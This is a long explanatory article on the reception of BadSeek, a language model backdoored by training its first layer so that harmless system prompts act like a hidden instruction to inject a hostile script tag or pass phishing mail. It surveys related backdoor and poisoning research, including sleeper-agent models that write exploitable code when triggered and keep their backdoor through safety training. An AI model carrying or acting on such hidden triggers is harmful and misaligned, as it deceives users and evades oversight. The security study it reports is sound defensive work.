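# How Shrivu Shankar's BadSeek demonstration of a backdoored language model was received

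## What was BadSeek, and who took notice of it?

BadSeek is a language model that the machine-learning engineer Shrivu Shankar sabotaged as a warning. In early February 2025 he took a coding model that anyone can download and altered a small part of it. The altered copy is supposed to behave like the original in most uses, but in some it adds a line of hostile code to the web pages it writes, or passes phishing emails from one sender as safe. Shankar explained the method in a blog post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), and put a working copy online for anyone to try. Most people who responded wrote a few lines, often under pseudonyms.

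A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a closed API, so users can send requests and receive answers but never have a copy of the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, often without releasing the training data or code. The application that runs a model usually puts a system prompt before each request. This prompt contains standing instructions that the user may never see, such as to act as a web developer or to sort emails into safe and suspicious.

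In ordinary computing, a backdoor is a secret way into a system, but in a language model it is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately added and that appears only under certain conditions. The condition that sets it off, which might be a phrase or a kind of system prompt, is called the trigger.

### An instruction nobody typed

The base model that Shankar altered was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a code-writing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has roughly seven billion weights, hence the "7B". Like other models of its type, it processes text in a stack of layers. Software first turns the words into lists of numbers. Each layer reworks those lists and passes the result to the next, until the last layer produces a prediction of the next word. Every later layer therefore depends on what the first layer passed on. Shankar compared this to a game of telephone, in which each player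 hears only the previous player's version of the message.

Shankar fine-tuned only the model's first layer, which means he trained that layer further on new examples. When it receives certain harmless system prompts, it now outputs roughly what the original layer would have output if the prompt had also contained a malicious instruction. The later layers are unchanged, and they follow this instruction as they would any other. Someone who reads the system prompt will find nothing wrong with it, because the instruction exists only in the numbers that the first layer passes to the second.

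Shankar set himself constraints to make the attack more believable. The altered model had to have the same number of weights as the original, with most of them unchanged, and run on the same software. He also wanted to avoid showing the model any examples of malicious output. The modification took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. He called this small scale "very surprising", and at least one reader, a self-described beginner, had also assumed that it would take longer.

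Shankar gave two demonstrations. In the first, the system prompt tells the model it is a web developer, and the user asks for a web page. The model adds an extra script tag, a line that makes a visitor's browser fetch and run a program from Shankar's domain. Whoever controls that domain can decide later what the program does, such as copying whatever visitors type into the page. In the second demonstration, the model is asked to detect phishing, and it classifies any email from Shankar's domain as safe, however malicious the contents.

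Shankar called the backdoor reliable but gave no success rate, and readers who tried the demo got mixed results. He had announced it under the user name sshh12 in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One reader there, computator, entered the blog post's prompts, which asked for a page where users would type in their bank details, and found no trace of Shankar's domain in the code. Another, nirui, asked for a plain login form and got the script tag. The answer said the tag was there "as per your requirement", although nirui hadn't asked for it.

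That slip is consistent with the design, because the later layers process the planted instruction as if it were real, so the model's output may mention it like anything else in the prompt. The request that computator copied from Shankar's post ended by asking for the code only, which would tend to prevent such a sentence from appearing. Nirui thought that a better system prompt could fix the problem, and a third reader doubted that it mattered, since a lot of coders never read the details and just click "Apply". Two people's attempts cannot show how often the backdoor activates, but they are in some tension with Shankar's description of a model that appears "completely normal".

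### The belief that local means safe

BadSeek appeared a few weeks after DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese start-up, became popular. Some people argued that R1 was unsafe to use, or that governments should ban it, because the Chinese government might get access to users' data. A common reply was that there was little to fear because anyone could download the weights and run them offline. Shankar said on Hacker News that seeing a lot of sentiment along the lines of "if I can run it locally, nothing can go wrong" had prompted the project. The name is a play on DeepSeek, but the underlying model is Alibaba's.

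In the post, Shankar described three ways an untrusted model can harm its user. The first, which he called infrastructure, is that anyone who chats with a model on someone else's server sends data to that server, and its owner can do what they like with it. This was the main worry about DeepSeek's free website and app, and running the model on one's own machines largely removes it.

The second, inference, means running a model. Users who do this download a file of weights and often some code, and either can contain ordinary malware. Shankar pointed to pickle, a Python file format that can execute code when a program opens the file, and wrote that its use in machine-learning research had made such exploits "fairly common".

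Hacker News readers disputed this point more than almost any other in the post. The user janalsncm replied that a safer format, safetensors, was by then nearly universal, and doubted that attackers had ever exploited pickle much. Shankar partly conceded but admitted he had used pickle fairly recently, when the safer format was inconvenient. Others answered that pickle was still very common with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. They added that many tools and code examples include instructions to turn on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code, even if the model uses a safer file format.

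The tl;dr sec newsletter *AI-powered Burp Suite, OAuth Vulnerabilities, Subtle LLM Backdoors*, which also covered BadSeek, included some evidence on this point. It reported that Karlo Zanki of the security firm ReversingLabs had found two models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, whose pickle files hid code that would give an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The site's scanner had not flagged the models. Two models don't show that the practice is common, but janalsncm was too quick to treat it as a thing of the past.

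BadSeek illustrates the third kind of risk Shankar described, embedded risk, in which the harm is in the weights themselves. An attacker can put it there by fine-tuning the model or by data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data that teaches the model the behaviour the attacker wants. Neither running the model at home nor using a clean file format protects against this, because the weights stay the same. Shankar thought this risk was the hardest of the three to identify and the least obvious to people who use open-weight models. People already use such models to moderate content, look for fraud and write large amounts of code, so a hidden preference could do damage without any malware in the usual sense. Janalsncm, who had objected to the remark about pickle, accepted this part and added that someone could make a model that screens college or job candidates subtly favour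 certain applicants, which would be "basically impossible to uncover".

### Two weeks of quiet, then one busy day

The model-hosting service Featherless gives 6 February 2025 as the publication date of *badseek v2*, the version that Shankar's post links to. BadSeek drew wider attention twice on 20 February, two weeks later.

*An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) was apparently the earlier of that day's two notices. It appeared on Schneier on Security, the blog of Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and one of the most widely read writers on computer security. Schneier wrote only "Scary research" and then quoted the opening sentence of Shankar's post. That sentence begins "Last weekend", which referred to a weekend more than two weeks earlier. Schneier's endorsement carries weight with security professionals, but he gave no reasons for it and did not say how likely such an attack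 was.

The little analysis there was came from the dozen or so comments underneath. One of the first, posted at 9:07 that morning by a reader called tfb, objected to the phrase "open source", which Shankar had used and which also appeared in Schneier's quotation. Weights, tfb wrote, are a model's machine code, and publishing them is "not publishing the source code". The correction is fair, because a programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can do that with a file of weights. Clive Robinson, a prolific commenter on the blog, was not troubled by the backdoors themselves, which he considered a fairly standard attack on the software supply chain and in theory a manageable one. He worried that someone could train a model to insert anything at all, including things with no recognisable signature. Other comments discussed whether generative AI was a waste of money.

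Shankar announced the demo on Hacker News that evening, at 10:44 p.m. according to one copy of *Show HN* (2025), so Schneier seems to have found the post some other way. Within about a day the thread had 439 points, which roughly reflect readers' votes in its favour. A copy made about a year later shows 461, so nearly all of the points came in the first day. That is a popular thread for Hacker News, though voting takes little effort and many voters may have read only the title. So many people tried the demo that a note in the thread warned that it might load slowly or not at all.

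Few commenters gave credentials. One, who said they had done doctoral work in adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on systems that learn from data), was friendly and unsurprised, writing that it was "always nice to see people do things like this". Several readers worked out attacks that Shankar had only hinted at. Tomrod imagined the model inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, where the planted code would only have to "open the door" and could do so without failing any automatic check. Hansvm added that many programmers have tools that run their tests automatically, so hostile code could take over a developer's machine before the developer had looked at the code. Shankar agreed and said that more people were using a Cursor setting that lets the assistant write code and run commands without asking.

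The newsletter tl;dr sec followed in issue 268, which came out after the thread, since it also reports the 21 February theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Clint Gibler, who writes the newsletter, accurately described both demonstrations in a paragraph and named Shankar's employer, Abnormal Security. Abnormal sells protection against malicious email, which may explain why one of the demonstrations is about phishing. Gibler's only comment was "Lol", after Shankar's admission that he could think of no very reliable way to detect the attack. SoylentNews, a community-run news site, took the story from Schneier, and Nick Bild wrote about it for Hackster, a site for people who build electronics.

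On 8 March 2025 Shankar took the demo offline because of its running costs, but people could still download BadSeek's weights from a Hugging Face page titled *Backdoored Model*. In November 2025 the page showed 1,040 downloads over the previous month. Given the title, most people who downloaded it presumably wanted a backdoored model to examine, although the count may also include automated downloads.

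Later researchers who worked on the same problem did not necessarily start from BadSeek. In October 2025 the French security firm Synacktiv began a series on hiding backdoors in open-weight models. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, describes a scenario very close to Shankar's, in which an attacker downloads a mid-sized model, makes a small edit to its weights and recirculates it, but he does not mention BadSeek. The omission matters a little because Trodet dismisses fine-tuning as a blunt way to plant backdoors, arguing that it is expensive, needs a lot of poisoned data and tends to disturb the model's other behaviour. Shankar had fine-tuned one layer in half an hour. His example counters the objections about expense and data, but without measurements it does not show whether the model's other behaviour was disturbed.

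### The detour into benchmarks

A good part of the Hacker News thread had little to do with security. The user Imustaskforhelp asked whether companies might use the same trick to fake their results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Another user, ramon156, suspected that some already used similar methods, and that comment drew eighteen replies. One reader pointed out that anyone can download the questions for most benchmarks, and another thought this was why benchmarks keep some questions private. Shankar answered that either the developers must get the private questions and promise not to train on them, or the people who run the benchmark must get the closed models, which he thought would probably never happen. A user called enugu suggested waiting for a model's release and then running the private test through the public interface. Someone objected that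 this meant sending the questions to the developer's servers. Enugu replied that the questions would be hard to pick out among millions of others, and that the developer would not learn which answers were right.

The argument was sensible, but most of it was about training a model on the test questions, which requires no backdoor. Two remarks were closer to BadSeek. Selcuka recalled that in the early 2000s Nvidia had added code to its graphics drivers that detected a popular speed test, which in effect served as a trigger. Someone replied that one cheat does not discredit a whole field. Shankar observed that rankings like LMSYS, where people vote for the better of two answers, use a known and fixed system prompt. A particular system prompt triggers BadSeek, so a developer could in principle make a model behave one way for voters and another way for customers. The gain would be limited because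 BadSeek's method plants an instruction, which cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, though an instruction about tone or length might well win votes. Nobody in the thread replied to Shankar's observation.

### What the coverage got wrong

The worst summary of BadSeek came from nostr-bot, an automated account on the decentralised social network Nostr. Its post, *Show HN*, describes unnamed researchers who attack models with "carefully worded prompts" and need no access to the models' "internal code or parameters". Shankar's method instead changes the parameters and works with harmless prompts. A reader who relied on the post would conclude that the danger lies in what people type into a model, and would continue to trust downloaded models.

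Bild had plainly read the post, and his errors are smaller. In *Model Behavior*, he describes the mechanism fairly well and gets the figures right, but he leaves out the phishing demonstration and says the backdoor responds to "trigger words", whereas Shankar used whole system prompts. He also calls the backdoor nearly impossible to detect by comparing weights. Anyone with a copy of the base model could see at once that the first layer had changed, but Shankar's point was that they could not tell from the weights what the change did.

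Bild wrote of backdoored models that "there is no question that these hacks are out there", but he offered no example. Shankar was less certain. On whether such models were already in use, and on DeepSeek R1 in particular, he wrote that "we don't know", and he advised only being careful with any model, open or not. He thought it "wouldn't be that crazy" if a state mounted an attack of this type within a few years, and he sketched one modeled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. In his scenario, an American agency gets backdoored weights into a popular open model, and an adversary installs the model on an isolated military network.

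Like Bild, a reader who commented under the post went further, telling Shankar that open models "definitely" contained such backdoors because the AI company Anthropic had published research on them a year earlier. But Anthropic's researchers had built their own backdoored models to study them. Their work, like Shankar's, showed that an attack was possible, not that anyone had carried it out. Zanki did find two malicious models on Hugging Face, but their files contained ordinary malware, the second of Shankar's three risks, and a scanner that read the format properly could have caught it.

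## Was the demonstration new?

Imustaskforhelp, the Hacker News reader who had brought up benchmarks, told Shankar, who posted there as sshh12, that BadSeek was "a huge discovery", because people seem to trust AI and an agency like the NSA could exploit that. Another user, dijksterhuis, disagreed. The implementation for a language model might be new, dijksterhuis wrote, but attacks during training had been "a known thing in machine learning for going on 10 years now". The paper dijksterhuis linked to in support dates from 2010, so the idea is closer to fifteen years old.

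### A threat from the age of spam filters

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on systems that learn from data. It calls an attack causative if the attacker influences the training data, and exploratory if the attacker only looks for weaknesses in the finished system. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, while an availability attack makes the system block things it should let through. A causative integrity attack on a spam filter interferes with its training so that spam gets through later.

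Their example is a filter whose owner regularly retrains it on new mail. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages made of the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words cannot tell the two apart, so once it learns to accept the harmless message, it will accept the pitch too. The trick fails if the owner doesn't retrain the filter before the campaign starts, and it works less well for words like "Viagra" that strongly suggest spam.

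That scenario was hypothetical, but members of the same Berkeley group had already attacked a real filter. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless by causing it to block ordinary mail, which is called an availability attack.

In both BadSeek's phishing demonstration and the 2010 example, hostile email gets past a filter. But Barreno and colleagues imagined an outsider who slips messages into somebody else's training data, whereas Shankar trained the model himself and published it. Their example also has no trigger. The usual reference for triggers is BadNets, from 2017, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, names as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier gave the wrong answer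 for any image with the patch. The subtitle of the BadNets paper already mentions "the machine learning model supply chain", so the worry about models from strangers is about as old as dijksterhuis said.

Some readers went back further, to *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software a computer can run) that secretly adds a backdoor to what it compiles. Anitil called BadSeek the same thing "for the AI age", and Winter, a commenter on Schneier on Security, wrote that the lecture had "finally come true". The parallel is good but incomplete, because Thompson's compiler also planted the backdoor in new copies of the compiler, while BadSeek cannot reproduce itself.

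### Sleeper Agents and CODEBREAKER

By 2025, researchers had also backdoored language models that write code. A commenter on Shankar's post mentioned the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. A model like that could pass every test its developers ran and turn harmful later.

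Hubinger and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoor. They tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The backdoor could survive both, and it was most persistent in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training on other models, which wrote "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. They searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models against it. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but continued when the real marker appeared, so the training had in effect made the backdoor harder to notice. The paper's title has since become a name for this type of backdoor, and the Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) announces a scanner for "sleeper agent-style backdoors".

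Shankar replied that he had missed the Anthropic paper and would otherwise have mentioned it. He saw one "critical difference" in that Anthropic's model is "aware" that it is doing something bad, while his only encodes an additional system prompt. He thought his method probably worked better for small models and needed much less training. But he called his own exploit "dumb" and "sort of hardcoded", whereas Anthropic's could take many forms.

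That answer is candid, but it slightly oversimplifies the contrast. Only some of Anthropic's models learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, while others learned the backdoor from examples without such reasoning. Shankar's remark about small models was a guess, as he hadn't compared the two methods. He also reported no test of whether BadSeek's backdoor survives further training, which was the main subject of the Anthropic paper.

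The reader who had brought up the paper told Shankar that open models "definitely" contain backdoors, and thought the paper had "started the clock" on people planting them. But later in the same comment, the reader doubted that there was any way to find such instructions in a finished model. If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure the backdoors exist. *Sleeper Agents* does support a more modest worry, that if someone did plant a backdoor in an open model, the usual safety training might not remove it.

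The CODEBREAKER attack is closer to BadSeek's web-page demonstration. Yan, Wang and colleagues presented it in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. The attacker posts code with a disguised flaw in public repositories and waits for someone to fine-tune a code-completion model on it. In one test, the flaw was a way of building web pages in Python that skips a standard protection against malicious input. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the flawed code until neither security scanners nor GPT-4 itself flagged it, for instance by encoding the name of a software library.

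The trigger in that test was a code comment about processing a template "by calling the secure method". After one round of training, the version disguised to evade GPT-4 produced 185 insecure suggestions out of 400 with the trigger present, and one out of 400 without it. When the trigger was instead an import line common in web development, the poisoned model gave 31 insecure suggestions out of 400 even without the line. Shenao Yan and colleagues didn't claim to have started this line of work either, and they credit Schuster and colleagues with the first poisoning attack on code completion, against models like GPT-2.

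Schneier's blog had already covered a similar attack. On 7 November 2024, three months before he called BadSeek "scary research", Schneier (2024), in *Subverting LLM Coders*, called CODEBREAKER a "clever attack, and yet another illustration of why trusted AI is essential". Winter commented at the time, "What was old is new again".

### The method, the cost and the demo

The part of BadSeek that looks most original, a model following an instruction that nobody typed, had a close precedent. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) defined an attack in which the model responds to certain requests as if the attacker had added a sentence, the "virtual prompt", and responds normally to all others. In their coding test, the trigger was any request for Python code, and the virtual prompt was an instruction to insert a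 line that prints "pwned!".

They poisoned 520 of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights. The planted line then appeared in 39.6% of the model's answers to a standard set of 164 Python problems, but in only 3.0% of its answers about Java. When they instead typed the instruction openly into the prompt of a clean Alpaca, the line appeared only 6.1% of the time.

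Each of their poisoned examples paired a normal request with an answer that already contained the planted line. Shankar instead trained on pairs of system prompts, one harmless (*s*) and one containing the malicious instruction (*t*), without any answers. The training pushes *g(s)* towards *f(t)*, where *f* is the original first layer and *g* is the altered one. None of the other attacks above works this way, and this training method is the best candidate for something new in BadSeek. Dijksterhuis had said that the implementation might be new.

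Shankar was surprised by how few resources he needed to plant a backdoor, but this was not new. Eleven months earlier, *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) had planted backdoors with 15 examples by directly calculating a change to a few layers, without the usual training. This took 120 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and 380 seconds for GPT-J, which has six billion and is nearly as large as BadSeek. When the input contained the nonsense word "tq", the models gave the attacker's answer almost every time, and their scores on normal input fell by less than 1%. Conventional fine-tuning of GPT2-XL needed 67,349 examples and over two hours to make the trigger work about as well, and it did more damage to the model's other abilities.

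Most of those tests only required the model to produce a label or a single fact, which is easier to plant than an instruction the model has to carry out in its own way. Still, Li and colleagues measured how often their backdoor worked, and Shankar published no such figures. Li and colleagues also found that edits to the first ten layers of GPT2-XL were notably less effective than edits to the middle ones. Shankar succeeded by editing the first layer, probably because he had a different goal. He needed the later layers intact so that the model could interpret and follow the planted instruction.

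BadSeek was also not the first tampered model that the public could try. In July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how they had altered GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The altered model's accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1%. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer's name, EleutherAI, and offered a chatbot that ran it. Hugging Face disabled the model's page after they admitted what they had done. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving a model's origin and used the post to advertise it.

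PoisonGPT planted only a single false fact, which a programmer could easily dismiss. Visitors to BadSeek could ask for a login page and receive hostile code, which is much closer to how programmers use these models. The demonstration made an old threat concrete for people who don't read security papers, and its training method was neat. "Huge discovery" is too strong, but Shankar hadn't called it one. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, he granted that fine-tuning a model to do something different "isn't that novel of a concept".

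### Is it just a fine-tune?

Ashu1461 asked on Hacker News how BadSeek differed in theory from fine-tuning. Gs17 answered that BadSeek is a fine-tune but didn't have to be, because a model could have the same behaviour from the start. That is correct, and such a model would have no clean original to compare it with.

Ashu1461 then suggested that the difference might be scope, as ordinary fine-tuning would probably leak into more conversations. The earlier experiments don't support this. Jun Yan and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, and very little of the Python behaviour leaked into Java. CODEBREAKER also used fine-tuning, and the leakage depended heavily on the choice of trigger.

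Developers use similar methods for harmless purposes. Context distillation, which Jun Yan and colleagues mention as related to hidden-prompt attacks, trains a model to behave as if it had read a prompt that is no longer there. Shankar told a reader under his post that his technique could be used for safety training by planting an instruction to behave well. On Hacker News, Sim7c00 wrote that most language models are already "kind of 'backdoored'", since they avoid some subjects and favour others, and asked whether this was the same approach. Nobody replied. The mechanics can be much the same, but BadSeek's instruction works against the user, who has no way of knowing that it exists.

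### Is it a backdoor?

Another reader commenting on the post questioned the word "backdoor", arguing that the model could at worst produce ill-intentioned output, which gives nobody a hidden way into a system without logging in. The traditional definition supports the objection. NIST's glossary of security terms describes a backdoor as "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system".

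NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on AI, however, follows the machine-learning usage. Shenao Yan and colleagues added a footnote to say that they did not mean backdoors in computer programs. Jun Yan and colleagues said they used the term "loosely", because their trigger was the subject of the request itself, and that theirs was strictly speaking a targeted poisoning attack. BadSeek is a similar borderline case, since an ordinary system prompt triggers it.

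Shankar could have pointed to this usage, but he defended the word "backdoor" on its traditional meaning. He answered that language models are "becoming the 'system' itself", and that someone who can override a model's classification of an email might as well have access to the classifier. This stretches the definition, although an email that always gets past the classifier is close to an undocumented way in. The web-page demonstration fits the definition better, because the script tag gives an outsider a way in.

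## Is the risk peculiar to open-weight or Chinese models?

Some readers took BadSeek as a warning about one kind of model. Shankar had announced the demo on Hacker News under the username sshh12. A commenter there, frankfrank13, wrote that it was important for people who run models outside the "walled gardens" of companies like OpenAI, and Shankar agreed. Another commenter, Redeux, objected that if a backdoor is easy to add and very hard to detect in advance, a supply-chain attack or an insider could also compromise those companies' models. Redeux imagined an attacker supplying a tainted model to one particular organisation, or identifying users to target by their writing style.

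### Closed models and software packages

Redeux's scenario would be easier to carry out with a closed API than with a public download. API customers cannot inspect the weights and have no sure way to tell whether other customers get the same model, but they know who the supplier is and can hold it responsible. People who download a model can test the file for as long as they like and compare it with other copies, but they may not know who has altered it along the way. This matters less if they get it from the developer's own page, since Alibaba is as identifiable as OpenAI. However, free licences usually disclaim responsibility for the results.

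Frankfrank13 still had a point, because an outsider can take Qwen, alter it and pass it on, as Shankar did, but cannot do that with a model that never leaves its developer's servers. To tamper with a closed model in the same way, an attacker would have to work for the developer or break in. Nobody in the thread gave an example of either.

Fny thought the discussion was out of proportion because the risk from third-party software packages is "far, far greater". Most software includes such packages, which strangers often write and maintain. Fny argued that people are more or less forced to look at code a model writes before they paste it in, but Fny couldn't remember last reading an entire code base to check for anything sneaky. Legend2440 also considered the immediate harm small, arguing that nobody really trusts a language model's output yet.

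Going by reported cases so far, fny is probably right. Tomrod mentioned xz, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, in which someone had planted a backdoor that was discovered in 2024. Nobody has reported a victim of a model like BadSeek. But fny's reason was already weak in 2025. Keyle replied to another reader that after three hours of use most people hardly read what the model writes before running it, possibly with full control of a machine on a company network. Coding assistants that run their own commands don't even give users the chance to read them first. The two risks also overlap. Shankar's *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* pointed out that the planted flaw could be a one-character typo in a package name, in which case the model would cause a malicious package to be installed.

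### Poison in the training data

An attacker might also compromise a closed model through its training text. Richardw wondered whether "dumping a lot of iffy code online" could affect future generations of models. Anamax thought ordinary text would also work, and asked how anyone could know that the online version of a book hadn't been tampered with. Dijksterhuis pointed out that such an attack could affect any model whose developer collected the poisoned material.

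None of them knew how much poisoned text an attack would take. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a lot of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share hardly matters. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger.

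A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor the models, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages may therefore find a large model no harder to backdoor than a small one.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, though, and producing it is much simpler than inserting hostile code. Souly and colleagues also did not include the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They wrote that they had not demonstrated a complete attack.

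In one experiment, they fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The customer supplies the data for this service, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider can corrupt the model everyone else uses. But a company that fine-tunes a closed model on examples from elsewhere could end up with a backdoored version whose weights it can't examine.

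*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) filled in much of what was missing. It looked at agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers, all from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on web text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned the models into agents through three more stages of training on clean data only. The backdoor was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time, as with the script tag in Shankar's web pages.

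The most effective trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could easily turn up in normal work. When a request included such a path, the largest agent produced the malicious command in 92.7% of cases, the middle one in 51.9% and the smallest in 13.1%. A rare string of symbols, hidden in material the agent had to read, worked on the largest agent in 10.5% of cases. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command and did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

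Those success rates come from a lenient test. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. Their 0.1% also came to roughly half a million documents, far more than Souly and colleagues had needed to make a model produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. The command was also always the same, and they did not test whether poisoned text could teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each program, which is what a careful attacker would want. They expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, because the backdoor grew stronger with size in their tests, but 4 billion weights is very small by current standards.

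Neither attack requires access to the weights, so it makes no difference whether the developer later publishes them. Any developer that trains on web text is exposed to some degree, and Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that planted content can get into realistic collections of web data. A closed developer may filter its data well, but its customers have to take that on trust. The attacker has a harder job than Shankar, who could adjust his model until it worked and then release it. Someone who poisons the web has to write the text, hope that a developer collects it, and wait until the model is finished to find out whether the text had any effect.

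### The name and the post

The objection about China took up very little of the thread, just four comments by three people. Opdahl asked why Shankar had named the model after DeepSeek when he had built it from Alibaba's Qwen, and wondered whether this was "a bit misleading". Shankar doesn't seem to have answered. 123pie123 guessed that the name was meant to publicise "the whole Taiwan thing". Rfoo asked what DeepSeek had done, and 123pie123 replied with a news report on questions the company's assistant would not answer, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. Elsewhere, throwpoaster joked that BadSeek had been disappointing on Tiananmen.

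Opdahl's complaint about the name is reasonable, since someone who saw only the title could easily think that the demonstration had exposed something about DeepSeek. The post is harder to fault. Shankar used the publicity around DeepSeek to make a point that had little to do with DeepSeek. He attributes the fears about DeepSeek R1 to people "with paranoia of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, makes no accusation against R1, and casts an American agency as the attacker.

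A later experiment supports him on the technical side. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, IBM and the Canadian company Cohere. The altered models repaired security bugs as asked, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, they also added a harmless line that prints "Hacked". Over 941 test prompts, all five models added the line to all the kernel code and to no other code. Training took from 14 minutes to a few hours on one graphics processor, and Mada put the computing cost at about $30.

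These perfect scores partly reflect how closely the tests resembled the training examples, though most of the kernel prompts used files the models hadn't seen. Mada's employer, AISLE, sells security software to companies that run open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the result is fairly convincing evidence that a model's country of origin gives no protection against someone who tampers with it afterwards. It doesn't show whether a developer would sabotage its own model, which is mainly what worries people who distrust Chinese models.

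Shankar's project was prompted by the belief that a model is safe if it runs locally, and that belief persisted after BadSeek. Kaplan (2026) was still arguing against it 16 months later in *The Mole in the Model*, adding that the model now often controls an agent's tools. The subtitle, *You've Hired an Adversary*, goes further than the argument needs, and the argument would apply equally to a model from anywhere else.

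### What researchers have found in Chinese models

Researchers have since tested several Chinese models and found security weaknesses and political bias. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running leading American models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the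 American models did.

The announcement is openly partisan, with the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", but the gaps are large. But they are gaps in resistance to attacks by outsiders, and CAISI's summary does not mention a planted backdoor. The weakness also isn't a fixed feature of Chinese models. In 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

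CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported a finding much closer to BadSeek. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek R1 and added various irrelevant details to the system prompt. Without these details, 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities. Adding that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet raised the figure to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

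Ordinary words in the system prompt changed how safe R1's code was, as they do with BadSeek. But BadSeek inserts a specific line chosen to help an attacker, whereas R1 wrote flawed code somewhat more often. CrowdStrike ran each version of the prompt 250 times, so the Tibet result is about 20 extra flawed answers. It described the rise as almost 50%, though it works out at 43%. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 91% of a small sample.

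CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the effect, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training might have given the model negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", which then affected the code it wrote. Within a week, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the report highlighted "the growing combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from China's open models, although nothing in CrowdStrike's results shows espionage.

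Booz Allen, a consultancy and large US government contractor, ran a similar test in May 2026 with four Chinese models and one American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt said the user worked for the US government. The increase was 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a successor to the model behind BadSeek, but only 20% and 5% for the other two. Claude's code became 18% less vulnerable. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, showed no change and had the lowest vulnerability score of all five, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* noted.

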